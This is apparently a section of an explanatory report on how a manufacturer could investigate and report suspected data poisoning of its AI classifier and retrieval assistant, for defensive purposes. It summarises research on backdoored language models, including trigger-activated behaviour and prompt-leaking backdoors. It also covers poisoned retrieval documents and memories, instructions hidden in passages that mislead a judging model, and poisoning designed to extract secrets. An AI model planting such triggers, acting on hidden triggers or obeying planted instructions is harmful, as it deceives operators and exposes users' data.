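*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding clean data to a poisoned training set can make the poisoning take effect. The researchers told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in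 German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% of them were poisoned. It vanished when all of them were.

A small image classifier behaved similarly, which matters more for Halvern's inspection line. The researchers took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to each and labelled them "7". After training on these, the classifier mistook other digits with a patch for a 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%. Digits without a patch were almost never affected.

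Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples settle an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German influence. Training attributes it to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The clean lists have the same task and no German influence, which leaves the name. They express this as a simple model:

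strength = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the strength to 76%.

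The formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4B, learned the backdoor without any clean data once it was trained on about 50,000 poisoned lists. The language-model experiments also used only two small models, and nobody has tested the effect in pre-training. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference, perhaps because their models always had plenty of ordinary text without the trigger for contrast.

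Even so, the result means that testing a suspect batch on its own is not a reliable way to investigate it. If Halvern suspects a batch of photographs from a contractor, its engineers might train a test model on that batch alone, find nothing wrong and clear it. The batch could still create a backdoor when they mix it with the rest of the training set. And because Halvern adds new photographs every week, a poisoned batch that had no effect in its first month might take effect later, after Halvern retrains the model with new photographs that are themselves clean.

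Inspecting the examples has limits too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

### Poisoned documents and memories

An attacker who can write to the retrieval store can corrupt a model's answers without changing the model. For example, the attacker could add a false revision of a specification that lists a lower torque for one bolt. The attack works only if the search software selects that document when an engineer asks about the bolt, and the model relies on it over any genuine revision also retrieved. The engineer then sees a confident answer with a source attached, which makes the error more persuasive than an ordinary hallucination.

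The effect starts when the search index next updates and should stop when Halvern removes the document and rebuilds the index. The fault is in the documents, so retraining or rolling back the model won't fix it, and testing the model alone won't reveal it. Halvern's 500 fixed questions would reveal it only if one of them concerned that bolt.

A planted document can also contain instructions, as in the EchoLeak attack. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for deployed systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, such instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. That seems right for Halvern's assistant, because far more people can send an engineer a document than can add one to the fine-tuning set.

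The two routes can also combine. In Anthropic's example, a web page contains a trigger phrase, and a backdoored model produces gibberish whenever it retrieves the page. Users would see a sudden failure just after a data refresh. Removing the page would restore normal service, but engineers might then close the case with the backdoor still in the model's weights.

Poisoned memory lasts longer than a poisoned conversation. If a planted document causes the assistant to save a note such as "this customer has approved the wider tolerance", the note can affect answers weeks after the document is gone. Only users who share that memory see the problem, so other staff can't reproduce it.

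False records can also become training data. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scheme in which people visit clinics with scripted symptoms, an AI scribe writes the false histories into medical records, and hospitals later use those records to train other AI systems. They have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent. Halvern would expose its assistant to the same risk if it fine-tuned it on saved conversations, and deleting the original note would no longer be enough to remove its effect on the assistant.

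### Why steady scores do not clear a model

Suppose one in 1,000 questions to Halvern's assistant concerns a torque value that an attacker has altered. If engineers choose 500 test questions at random, the chance that none of them concerns that value is 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰). If one does, the wrong answer lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within the normal variation from week to week.

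Adding more test questions hardly helps detect a backdoor. An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that nobody would type by accident, so even 50,000 ordinary questions would probably miss it. Zhang and colleagues found that without the trigger, models with the gibberish backdoor produced output that was indistinguishable in perplexity from that of clean models.

Halvern's rule of opening a case when accuracy falls will therefore catch availability poisoning and clumsy targeted attacks, but miss many dangerous targeted attacks. The first sign of those is more likely to be one strange output that an engineer or inspector reports. Staff shouldn't close such a report just because the weekly scores look normal. If there is other evidence of tampering, such as an unexplained login to the labelling system, they should keep poisoning as a suspected cause even if no score has fallen.

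### Poisoning that makes a model leak

Poisoning can also cause leaks of controlled data. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone who adds data to a training set can make the model reveal more about other people's data in the same set.

Researchers trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text containing hidden canaries. Each canary was a random six-digit number placed after a known passage. As in an exposure test, the attacker ranked every possible number by likelihood, but measured that likelihood relative to models that had never trained on the canary. The attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the right number without poisoning, and 230 with 64 poisoned insertions.

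The poison trained the model to predict different text after the passage. The model then gave every six-digit number a very low probability, so the small increase from having trained on the real number was easier to see.

The figure of 230 depends on the strong assumption that the attacker also chose the text before the secret. When the attacker could not choose that text, poisoning raised the canaries' average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, which corresponds to about 3.5 times fewer guesses. The attacker also had to know at least eight tokens of the text just before the number. No ordinary user would have seen a leak, because the secret could be found only by systematically comparing guesses.

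Poisoning made membership inference more accurate too. In an image classifier, eight poisoned examples raised the share of targeted training images that the attacker could identify from 7% to 59%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a cruder attack that exposed everybody's data, the attacker supplied half the training set and gave every example in that half the same label. Mislabelling on that scale would probably lower accuracy as well, so it might produce both warning signs. The attack is realistic only where a few organisations pool their data, unlike at Halvern, where no outsider supplies half of the photographs.

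Later work comes closer to a visible leak. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) targeted secrets in records with a fixed format, such as identity numbers on a form. They added similar records with false values, designed so that training would make the model less likely to produce values close to the real one. The model then had to memorise the real record to fit it. An attacker who could only contribute data extracted up to 86% of the secrets from language models, without a noticeable loss of general quality. One who could also change the training procedure reached 100%.

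Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can influence a model, stopped the poisoned models from producing the secrets directly. But an attacker who could query a model's loss on possible secrets could still identify the real one, unless the developers added so much noise that the model became much less useful.

Other researchers have moved the attack to a different part of the supply chain:

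- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "privacy backdoors", in which an attacker publishes a tampered pre-trained model. When a company fine-tunes it, outsiders can more easily tell which records the company used. Researchers have mostly tested this on smaller models.
- *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) objects that the 2022 kind of attack requires the attacker to inject data and know the targets in advance. It demonstrates an attack through the program code that comes with a model, which finds secrets during fine-tuning without either condition.

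A model can also leak its current input instead of what it memorised. Zhang and colleagues planted several backdoors, one of which made models repeat their private prompt after a trigger. In models with more than one billion weights, it revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written extraction attack on clean models. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that four fine-tuned models handled private information normally until a trigger word appeared, and then disclosed more of it. If this happened at Halvern, the retrieval log would show the leaked specification in the input, and permissions might be correct, but the fault would be in the weights.

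How much of this could happen at Halvern depends on who can write to the fine-tuning set. A supplier whose test reports go into it would know the company's templates and could probably guess which foundation model the assistant uses. The data-only attack by Al Mamun and colleagues mainly requires this knowledge and a way to question the finished assistant. The attack works better on short values in a standard form, such as a heating time, than on whole paragraphs of a specification.

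All of these results come from researchers attacking their own models. They show that poisoning can cause a leak, but not how often it does. Ordinary memorisation is enough to explain why the assistant's weights contain the furnace sentence. But if Halvern's records show that an outsider added near-copies of the specification with altered values before the fine-tuning, investigators should list poisoning as a suspected cause.

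## Telling data poisoning from ordinary failure

Halvern's engineers have confirmed that 200 wrong labels made the classifier miss cracked brackets, but they don't know whether somebody changed those labels on purpose. How suddenly performance fell is the easiest clue to check, but it is also one of the weakest.

### The abrupt-versus-gradual rule

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published the rule of thumb in joint guidance in May 2025. They consider drift more likely if changes are gradual, and an attack more likely if changes are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions". They reason that attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and significantly. They cite no study for the rule.

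There is a reasonable case for treating a sudden performance drop as a sign of poisoning. Much drift has gradual causes, such as a worn tool, a dirty lens or a slow change in customers' orders. An attacker who wants to do damage before anyone reacts has a motive to do it all at once. Halvern also replaces its classifier every week, so a week of poisoned labels takes effect in a single step, though a week of honest mistakes does too.

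Many ordinary faults appear suddenly. Two of the agencies' examples of drift, the change of units and the merger, can happen overnight. When duplicate entries in a file crashed Cloudflare's network in 2025, its engineers first suspected an attack. Anthropic's misrouting fault became much more common on the day of a routine change to its servers.

Poisoning can also occur without a sudden drop in performance. An attacker who changes five labels a week may cause no drop for months, and a backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

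Retraining, the usual response to drift, can itself add poisoned data to the training set. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, study companies that use a second model, a drift detector, to find new files that look unlike the training data. The company adds the most unusual files to the training set and retrains its malware classifier. An attacker uploads harmless programs containing a hidden pattern to a public platform where the company collects files. The attacker wants the retrained classifier to pass malware that contains the pattern but stay accurate on other files. The poisoned files are correctly labeled, because the programs are harmless. Yang and colleagues also found that some attacks that fool the classifier don't work well against the drift detector, so running both gives some protection.

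Something similar could happen at Halvern if a supplier put blue dots on sound brackets. The classifier might learn to pass any bracket with a blue dot. Inspectors would find no errors if they rechecked the labels, because the brackets with dots were correctly labeled as sound.

Statistical drift alarms can't distinguish poisoning from ordinary change. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), most researchers define drift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. The paper objects that this definition doesn't reveal which part of the process producing the data has changed. A saboteur who relabels photographs also changes that distribution. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that drift can make a model's decisions wrong without changing the observed data, so normal-looking inputs aren't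 evidence of tampering.

### Weighing several pieces of evidence

Investigators can combine clues with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the clue if poisoned ÷ chance of the clue if not poisoned)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. The numbers below are invented and start from a 1% chance that poisoning caused a drop, or odds of 1 to 99.

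| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of poisoning | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Unexplained change in the provenance record | 20 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Errors concentrated in one class | 5 | 100 to 99 | 50% |

A ratio of 20 would be right if such a change turned up in 80% of poisonings and 4% of ordinary failures.

The same method shows that the abrupt-versus-gradual rule is of little use on its own. If abrupt drops were twice as common in poisonings as in ordinary failures, an abrupt drop would raise the probability of poisoning from 1% to 2%. If they were ten times as common, the probability would rise to 9%, and an ordinary fault would still be far more likely.

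Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among both ordinary failures and poisonings, concentrated errors are equally common with or without an unexplained change in the record. This is often false. For example, an inspector trying to correct a group of cracked-bracket labels might make a mistake and forget to log the reason for the change, which would produce both clues. If errors are concentrated in 80% of the ordinary failures that begin with an unexplained change, and in all such poisonings, the second ratio is only 1.25, and the probability of poisoning rises to 20% instead of 50%.

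New facts may replace a clue instead of adding to it. If somebody finds an approved request for the label change, the change is no longer unexplained, and investigators should remove the factor of 20. The probability of poisoning is then about 5%, based on the concentrated errors alone.

The more likely a search is to detect tampering, the more a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that tampering occurred. Suppose the access logs would reveal 60% of tampering and never raise a false alarm. Clean logs then have a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which would reduce a 50% probability of tampering to 29%. If an intruder could have edited the logs, the reduction should be smaller.

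### Choosing the starting probability

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. With the same ratios of 20 and 5, starting at 0.1% gives 9%, and starting at 5% gives 84%.

In Brennen's count of 169 AI incidents, 95% were unintentional. The share of sudden performance drops caused by poisoning could be quite different from the remaining 5%. That 5% is only eight or nine incidents, and it covers every kind of attack, including model theft. The unintentional incidents include discrimination and user error, which have nothing to do with a sudden loss of accuracy.

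The count also covers only 1988 to 2021, before ChatGPT's release and before many companies connected language models to their own documents. It relies on news media, which are more likely to hear about an AI system that harms the public than about altered labels inside a factory, because companies have little reason to announce the latter.

In some publicly known cases, people have corrupted what a deployed system learns. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in March 2016 and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, although Tay produced some of its offensive messages by repeating what users told it to say. Google's Elie Bursztein wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts in a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. Members of the public could supply data to both systems, but only Halvern's staff and a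 few suppliers can add to its training set, so Halvern can't use these cases to estimate its own rate of poisoning.

Poisoning public data can be cheap. The joint guidance describes "split-view" poisoning, in which an attacker buys expired web addresses listed in a public data set and replaces the images or text there. Buying enough addresses to poison a data set often costs about $1,000, and in one case cost as little as $60. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia shortly before one of its scheduled snapshots, and the guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. These figures don't measure how often anyone carries out such attacks.

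Halvern's own closed cases are a better starting point. If Halvern has investigated 40 sudden drops and found no poisoning, the true share of drops caused by poisoning could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. It should count only cases in which somebody checked the data's history. Otherwise, years of careless investigations would look like evidence that poisoning is rare. It should also raise the starting figure for a system that outsiders can write to, and try more than one value. If the conclusion changes when the starting figure goes from 1% to 3%, the evidence is too weak to settle the case.

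### The order of the investigation

Investigators should start with the checks that are cheap and leave the evidence unchanged.

Investigators can use a program to list everything added, removed or changed between the training sets of the last good model and the faulty one. The program should compare the photographs' hashes as well as the labels, because somebody may have replaced an image and kept its file name. The joint guidance recommends a signed, append-only database, in which nobody can overwrite an earlier entry unnoticed. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the agencies advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database. If the two training sets are identical, poisoning of the training set can't explain the difference between the models, and investigators should look at the training program and the serving software. Both models could still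 contain an older backdoor.

**Investigators should check who had access.** For every suspicious change, they need the account, time, device and stated reason. This includes changes made by scripts and suppliers' accounts, which people tend to forget. The agencies recommend that whoever revises the data sign the revision digitally, but a signature only identifies a key, which somebody else may have used. The login of an insider with permission to edit labels will also look ordinary.

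**Grouping errors can help narrow down their cause.** The classifier missed 12 defects among 200 defective brackets, and 10 of them were cracks, although cracks make up only about a sixth of bracket defects. If every defect were equally easy to miss, chance would produce such a result less than once in a million times. However, a new alloy or one confused inspector could easily produce the same pattern. Investigators should therefore group the errors by camera, supplier, shift and inspector too. If the classifier misses cracks equally often on photographs from every camera, a faulty camera becomes less likely. If it misses them only in one supplier's castings, engineers should find out what changed in them.

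Engineers can look for a bad batch of data by retraining without suspect batches. Suppose the new data arrived in 64 batches and one of them caused the drop in accuracy. Engineers retrain without batches 1 to 32. If accuracy recovers, the bad batch is among those 32; otherwise, it is among the other 32. They then leave out half of the group that contains the bad batch and repeat. Each round halves the number of suspect batches, so the search takes six rounds (2⁶ = 64). Because training is partly random, three runs per round would be safer, for a total of 18.

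Engineers should keep the rest of the data in every run because Clarke and colleagues' experiments showed that a poisoned batch can look harmless on its own and take effect only alongside clean data. The search also fails if several batches contributed to the drop. When wrong labels only slightly outnumber right ones for some kind of crack, removing any of several batches may restore accuracy, and the search will end at a batch that is no worse than the others. As a check, engineers should retrain with only the suspected batch removed, and then with only an unsuspected batch of the same size removed.

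**Trace influential examples.** Investigators can also start from one missed crack and look for the training photographs that taught the classifier to pass it. Retraining once without each photograph would answer the question directly, but 10,000 photographs would need 10,000 retrainings. A cheaper method, TracIn, uses models saved during training:

influence = Σ (step size × g₁ · g₂)

Here g₁ is the gradient for a training photograph, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that photograph. g₂ is the gradient for the missed crack, calculated with the wrong answer, "sound", as its label. The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, and Σ adds these totals across all the saved models. A high score means training on the photograph probably pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

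Inspectors then recheck the highest-scoring photographs. Many will be legitimate, because a correctly labelled photograph of a sound bracket with a crack-like scratch can also have a strong influence. A high score is a reason to check a photograph's history, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

**Scanning for backdoors.** One way to scan an image classifier is to search for the smallest patch that makes it assign every image to a chosen class. Neural Cleanse, a well-known version from 2019, repeats this for each class and flags any class that needs an unusually small patch. Comparing classes this way is hardly possible when there are only two, "sound" and "defective", so Halvern can instead compare the suspect model's patch with those for several models trained without the suspect data. If a 30-pixel patch makes the suspect model pass cracked brackets, but each of the others needs a patch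 of at least 900 pixels, the engineers should look for the 30-pixel pattern in the training photographs. A scan that finds nothing doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the trigger may be large or a natural feature such as a coating.

Investigators can also test the data itself. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves that poisoned items can't be "exchangeable" with clean data, meaning they can't be shuffled in among clean items without making a statistical difference. An effective trigger attack must therefore leave some trace that a suitable test can find. The test needs some data known to be clean, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker might make every item look normal and leave only the order and frequency of items unusual.

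### Tracing a planted document

Investigators of a retrieval store can remove a document and ask the question again without retraining anything. Recent tools automate the search for the document to remove.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that starts from a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It retrieves the most relevant passages and uses a language model to judge whether each one encourages that answer. It sets aside the passages that do and searches again until enough harmless ones remain. In tests with three attacks and three question sets, it classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly.

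RAGForensics also offers a test for ordinary error. Investigators remove the suspect passages and repeat the question. If the wrong answer persists, the researchers conclude that no attack caused it. This conclusion may be wrong if the tool missed a poisoned passage, which would also make the wrong answer persist.

This problem is serious for some attacks. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, tested RAGForensics on Phantom, an attack that makes a system refuse to answer. The tool missed 79% of the poisoned passages in one collection and 87% in another, apparently because instructions hidden in the passages misled the model judging them. After the passages it found were removed, the attack still worked on 90% and 74% of the questions, so investigators using the persistence test would have wrongly ruled out an attack.

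The later paper's tool, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's judgement. It scores each passage on its similarity to the question, as measured by the search software, on how well it helps a second model predict the question, and on how strongly it pushes that model towards the wrong answer. It standardises and averages the three scores, then uses the result to divide the passages into poisoned and harmless groups. In the main tests, covering nine attacks, it flagged at most 3% of harmless passages as poisoned and missed at most 1% of poisoned ones.

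These results apply only to incidents that were attacks. RAGOrigin always treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned, so after an honest error it might flag documents that nobody poisoned. RAGForensics has a similar weakness. If a Halvern engineer forgot to delete an old specification with a lower torque, it would push the model toward the wrong answer just as a forgery would. Investigators therefore still need the document's history. RAGForensics also can't trace untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer instead of a particular one.

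*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a tool that tries to find the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. It hides one passage of the logged input at a time and reruns the model to see whether the wrong answer disappears, then does the same with sentences and phrases inside the most suspicious passage. Cui and Liu scored its accuracy with F1, which is 1 only if the tool marks all of the poisoned characters and no others. Average scores for the five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one collection and from 0.69 to 0.96 on another with more varied and confusing passages.

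The scores cover only wrong answers that matched a planted claim. On the harder collection, 29% to 48% of the answers from one model, Gemma, matched none of the planted claims and weren't simple refusals. Cui and Liu call this outcome "confusion". Several conflicting passages may have contributed to such answers, so failing to find a single sentence responsible doesn't rule out poisoning. RAGCharacter also needs the complete retrieval log, including the exact text that the model received.

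### CoSAI's two-step playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has a two-step sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data. First, a program scans the data for unusual labels or a shift in its distribution, with a default anomaly threshold of 0.85. Then a person compares the results with known poisoning patterns, following the instruction to "review anomaly scores and confirm poisoning likelihood".

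The scan is a sensible way to choose which photographs to inspect first, and it is good that a person reviews the results. But an anomaly score only measures how unusual a photograph is. Harmless photographs of a new alloy will look unusual too, and a careful attacker will try to make poisoned photographs look ordinary. CoSAI doesn't explain how to choose the threshold or how many harmless photographs would exceed it. If 1% of 10,000 harmless photographs did, the reviewer would have 100 false alarms to examine.

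The second step also encourages the reviewer to confirm the conclusion suggested by the playbook's title, because it has no outcome for drift, a labelling mistake or insufficient evidence. CoSAI's sample playbook for memory attacks is better in this respect, because it includes a check for whether an entry is suspicious and lets the case end if it isn't. Under the wider framework, investigators should also assess who was responsible and whether they targeted the organisation, but the poisoning playbook doesn't include this.

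Halvern can use the scan but replace the second step. The reviewer would check each flagged item's history, who had access and whether retraining without it helps, then choose "ordinary fault", "poisoning" or "unexplained" and grade their confidence in that choice.

### Why proof of cause is not proof of intent

If accuracy recovers whenever engineers retrain the model without a particular batch of data, but not when they leave out other batches, that batch caused the drop. The experiment can't show whether somebody put the bad labels there deliberately or by mistake. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the research organisation MITRE, notes that accidental threats may have consequences similar to those of hostile ones.

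Evidence of intent has to come from what people did. Signs include changes made through somebody else's account, attempts to delete the log, a program written to select only cracked brackets, and messages about the plan. A motive is weak evidence, because many people may have one. Errors that all go in one direction can also come from an honest mistake. For example, an inspector who misunderstands the limit for hairline cracks will consistently label defective parts as sound.

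Investigators can test that explanation by mixing the disputed photographs into the inspector's normal work without showing the old labels. A misunderstanding is likely if the inspector labels them as sound again, and less likely if the inspector now labels them as cracked, though tiredness or a software slip could still explain the earlier labels. The inspector shouldn't know about the investigation beforehand, since a guilty one would give the right answers.

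The grades of confidence apply to the cause and the intent separately:

| Evidence so far | Wrong labels caused the drop | Somebody poisoned the data |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cracks rose after retraining | Suspected | Suspected |
| Crack labels changed without explanation, while the camera and software stayed the same | Probable | Suspected |
| Correcting those labels repeatedly restores accuracy | Confirmed | Suspected |
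| An outsider apparently used an inspector's account, and checks weaken the honest explanations | Confirmed | Probable |
| A record shows that somebody deliberately selected and changed the labels | Confirmed | Confirmed |

A calculated probability of 50% doesn't make poisoning "probable" without the specific evidence that this grade requires.

### The bracket labels

Halvern's investigators compare the training sets of the last good classifier and the faulty one. Of the 200 wrong labels, 12 were wrong from the start. The other 188 were originally "defective", and somebody changed them to "sound" in two sessions on the Friday and Saturday nights before the retraining. The sessions lasted 23 minutes in total, and nobody recorded a reason for the changes.

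The engineers retrain the classifier three times with only the 188 labels restored, and it misses about 1% of defects each time. In three more runs they correct only the 12 original mistakes, and the classifier still misses about 6%. The late changes therefore caused the drop.

Both sessions used the account of an inspector who was on holiday and denies logging in. They came through the company's remote-access system from a computer that had never used the account before. Investigators consider two innocent explanations. A colleague might have borrowed the account to make a correction, but nobody remembers doing so, and two other inspectors independently label 185 of the 188 brackets as cracked. A script that copies labels between systems might have overwritten them, but its log has no record of a run on either night.

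The investigators start with a 1% probability of poisoning and treat the unexplained edits and the concentrated errors as overlapping clues, which gives the earlier figure of 20%. They guess that the strange login is 30 times as likely if the data was poisoned as if it was not. This raises the odds of poisoning from 25:99 to 750:99, or about 88%. The factor of 30 is a judgement, and a factor of 10 would give 72%.

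On Tuesday they record the wrong labels as the confirmed cause and poisoning as probable. They still don't know who used the computer, or whether that person meant to change how the classifier worked. They also search for everything else that came from the same computer, and find that someone had used it a month earlier to add 40 photographs of sound brackets through a supplier's account. All 40 are labelled correctly, but the engineers set them aside because correctly labelled photographs can still contain a trigger.

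## Who must be told, and by when

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, which may be long before it knows the cause. Halvern's investigators concluded that poisoning was probable eight days after the first missed cracks, and a 72-hour deadline could have expired by then. Laws and contracts also have their own definitions of an incident, so Halvern's severity ratings don't determine what it must report.

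The main rule for US defence contractors is a contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It is part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's additions to the government's general purchasing rules.

### How the clause defines an incident

The clause defines a cyber incident as "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that lead to a compromise, or that harm or could harm a system or the data it holds. A compromise is either "disclosure of information to unauthorized persons" or a violation of a system's security policy in which there may have been "unauthorized intentional or unintentional disclosure, modification, destruction, or loss" of something.

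Neither definition mentions an attacker, and the word "unintentional" covers mistakes. Modification counts as well as disclosure, so altered labels can be a compromise even if nobody saw any controlled data. The words "may have occurred" mean a company can't wait for proof.

The definition of a cyber incident is less clear about accidents. An assistant that answers a question over the company's network is taking an action through a computer network, so on a plain reading an accidental leak qualifies. A lawyer could argue that "actions taken" refers to actions against the system, since other parts of the clause deal with compromised computers and malicious software. The plain reading seems better, because the definition of a compromise would hardly need to include unintentional disclosure if accidents never counted. The plain reading is also safer for Halvern.

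The duty applies only if the incident affects covered defence information, a system that handles it, or support that the contract designates as operationally critical. Covered defence information is roughly the CUI that a contractor receives or produces for a defence contract, including drawings, specifications and data sets with a military or space application. Information that Halvern developed for the contract can qualify even if it isn't marked.

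### The 72-hour report and the 90-day copies

A contractor that discovers such an incident must report it within 72 hours through DIBNet, a Defense Department website. It must also review its systems for evidence that covered information was compromised, and identify the computers, data and user accounts involved. The clause doesn't extend the 72 hours for weekends or an unfinished review.

It doesn't define "discovery" either. Halvern should count the deadline from when an employee first had facts that fit the definition of an incident. If it counted from when the incident commander declared an incident, it could postpone the deadline by postponing the declaration, and the government would be unlikely to accept that.

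To file a report, a contractor needs a medium-assurance certificate, a digital identity that the department has approved. Halvern should get one in advance and download DIBNet's list of required details at the same time.

The contractor must then keep images (complete copies) of all affected systems it knows about, and the relevant monitoring and network data, for at least 90 days after submitting the report. During that time the department can ask for the copies or decline them. It can also ask for further information or equipment for a forensic analysis. If Halvern reports on 4 December, it must keep everything until at least 4 March. That would include the assistant's retrieval store and logs. It would also include the classifier's training set and the suspect model, which weekly retraining might otherwise overwrite.

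Copying a vendor's server is harder, because other customers may be using the same machine. If an outside cloud provider stores, processes or transmits covered defence information, the clause requires the contractor, here Halvern, to ensure that the provider meets a government security standard for cloud services and complies with the same duties to report, preserve evidence and give access. Halvern and its vendor should therefore agree before deployment on what they will copy from a shared system.

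Another duty is hard to apply to AI systems. A contractor that isolates malicious software must send it to the department's Cyber Crime Center, not to the contracting officer. The clause defines malicious software as software or firmware intended to perform an unauthorised process. A photograph with a false label isn't software. A model file with a backdoor comes closer to meeting the definition, although nobody wrote the backdoor as code. Halvern should ask the center before sending either.

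If Halvern is a subcontractor, it reports directly to the department and gives the report number to the company above it in the contract chain as soon as practicable.

### Applying the clause at Halvern

**A leak inside the company.** If the assistant shows part of a controlled specification to a sales employee who had no right to see it, the disclosure is a compromise, and on the plain reading the 72 hours start when somebody notices. If Halvern establishes in that time that the employee was entitled to see the document after all, it has nothing to report. Otherwise it should report the leak. The employee's nationality also matters, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States.

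If a filter blocked the output, nobody saw the passage in that answer. But the same wrong permission may have exposed the document in other answers, so Halvern should search the retrieval log for that document before deciding not to report.

**A leak outside the company.** The leak to the test-rig contractor is the clearest case. The contractor reported it at 9:10 on Tuesday, so Halvern's report is due by 9:10 on Friday, even if Halvern finds the cause quickly. The report should cover all nine answers and all four contractors found in the retrieval log, not only the person who complained. If engineers find the memorised sentence later, they should report this in an update. The update can mention that it is unsettled whether the weights are themselves controlled data.

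**Suspected poisoning with no disclosure.** On Monday, Halvern knew only that the classifier was missing more cracks. That probably didn't start the 72-hour reporting period, since nothing yet pointed to an action through a network. Suppose that at 3 p.m. on Thursday, investigators learned that somebody had used the account of an inspector who was on holiday to change labels. This fits the second kind of compromise, an apparent breach of security policy in which an unauthorised modification may have occurred. The 72 hours would end at 3 p.m. on Sunday, two days before the investigators graded poisoning as probable.

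Whether Halvern must report also depends on what the photographs show. If some show parts made to a defence contract's controlled drawings, the classifier's system may well handle covered defence information. If they show only commercial parts, the false labels may fall outside the clause. However, whoever changed the labels came in through the company's remote-access system, so Halvern has to find out whether the same account could open controlled specifications. If it can't rule out that someone opened them, it should report.

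The deadline for reporting the cracked brackets may be shorter than the one for reporting the labels. US aviation rules can require the manufacturer of an approved part to tell the Federal Aviation Administration within 24 hours of determining that a defective part has left its quality system and could cause any of the serious failures they list. A supplier without its own approval would normally have to warn its customer. These duties depend on the defect, regardless of why the classifier missed it.

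### The suspended certification programme

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether defence contractors have the security measures their contracts require. The department suspended CMMC's second phase in July 2026, but the 72-hour reporting deadline still applies because CMMC doesn't set it. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, confirms that the DFARS clause remains fully in force.

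McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) gives the original CMMC schedule. Phase I, which requires contractors to assess themselves, began on 10 November 2025. Phase II would have brought in outside assessors a year later for contracts at the second of three security levels, and two more phases were due in 2027 and 2028. The July decision suspended all three later phases. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), by the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name), states that the self-assessments remain in place.

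The pause has outlasted the 60-day review. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments but keep the underlying security duties, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The pause was still in effect at a congressional hearing on 18 November. Between those dates, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes to the programme.

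A customer can still insist on an outside assessment. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, which assesses contractors and so has an interest in the results. Only 10.6% of the subcontractors surveyed said the companies above them had paused their CMMC requirements, and 76.6% had heard nothing from those companies about the pause.

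At the November hearing, small contractors also complained that agencies and larger companies mark CUI inconsistently. A whole package of drawings may carry a marking when only a small part needs protection, so a company can't quickly tell whether a leaked fragment is reportable. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company, asked for a way to get an answer from the government by a set deadline. Halvern would do best to settle doubtful markings when documents enter the retrieval store, since three days may be too short to get a reply after a leak.

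### What Congress has required so far

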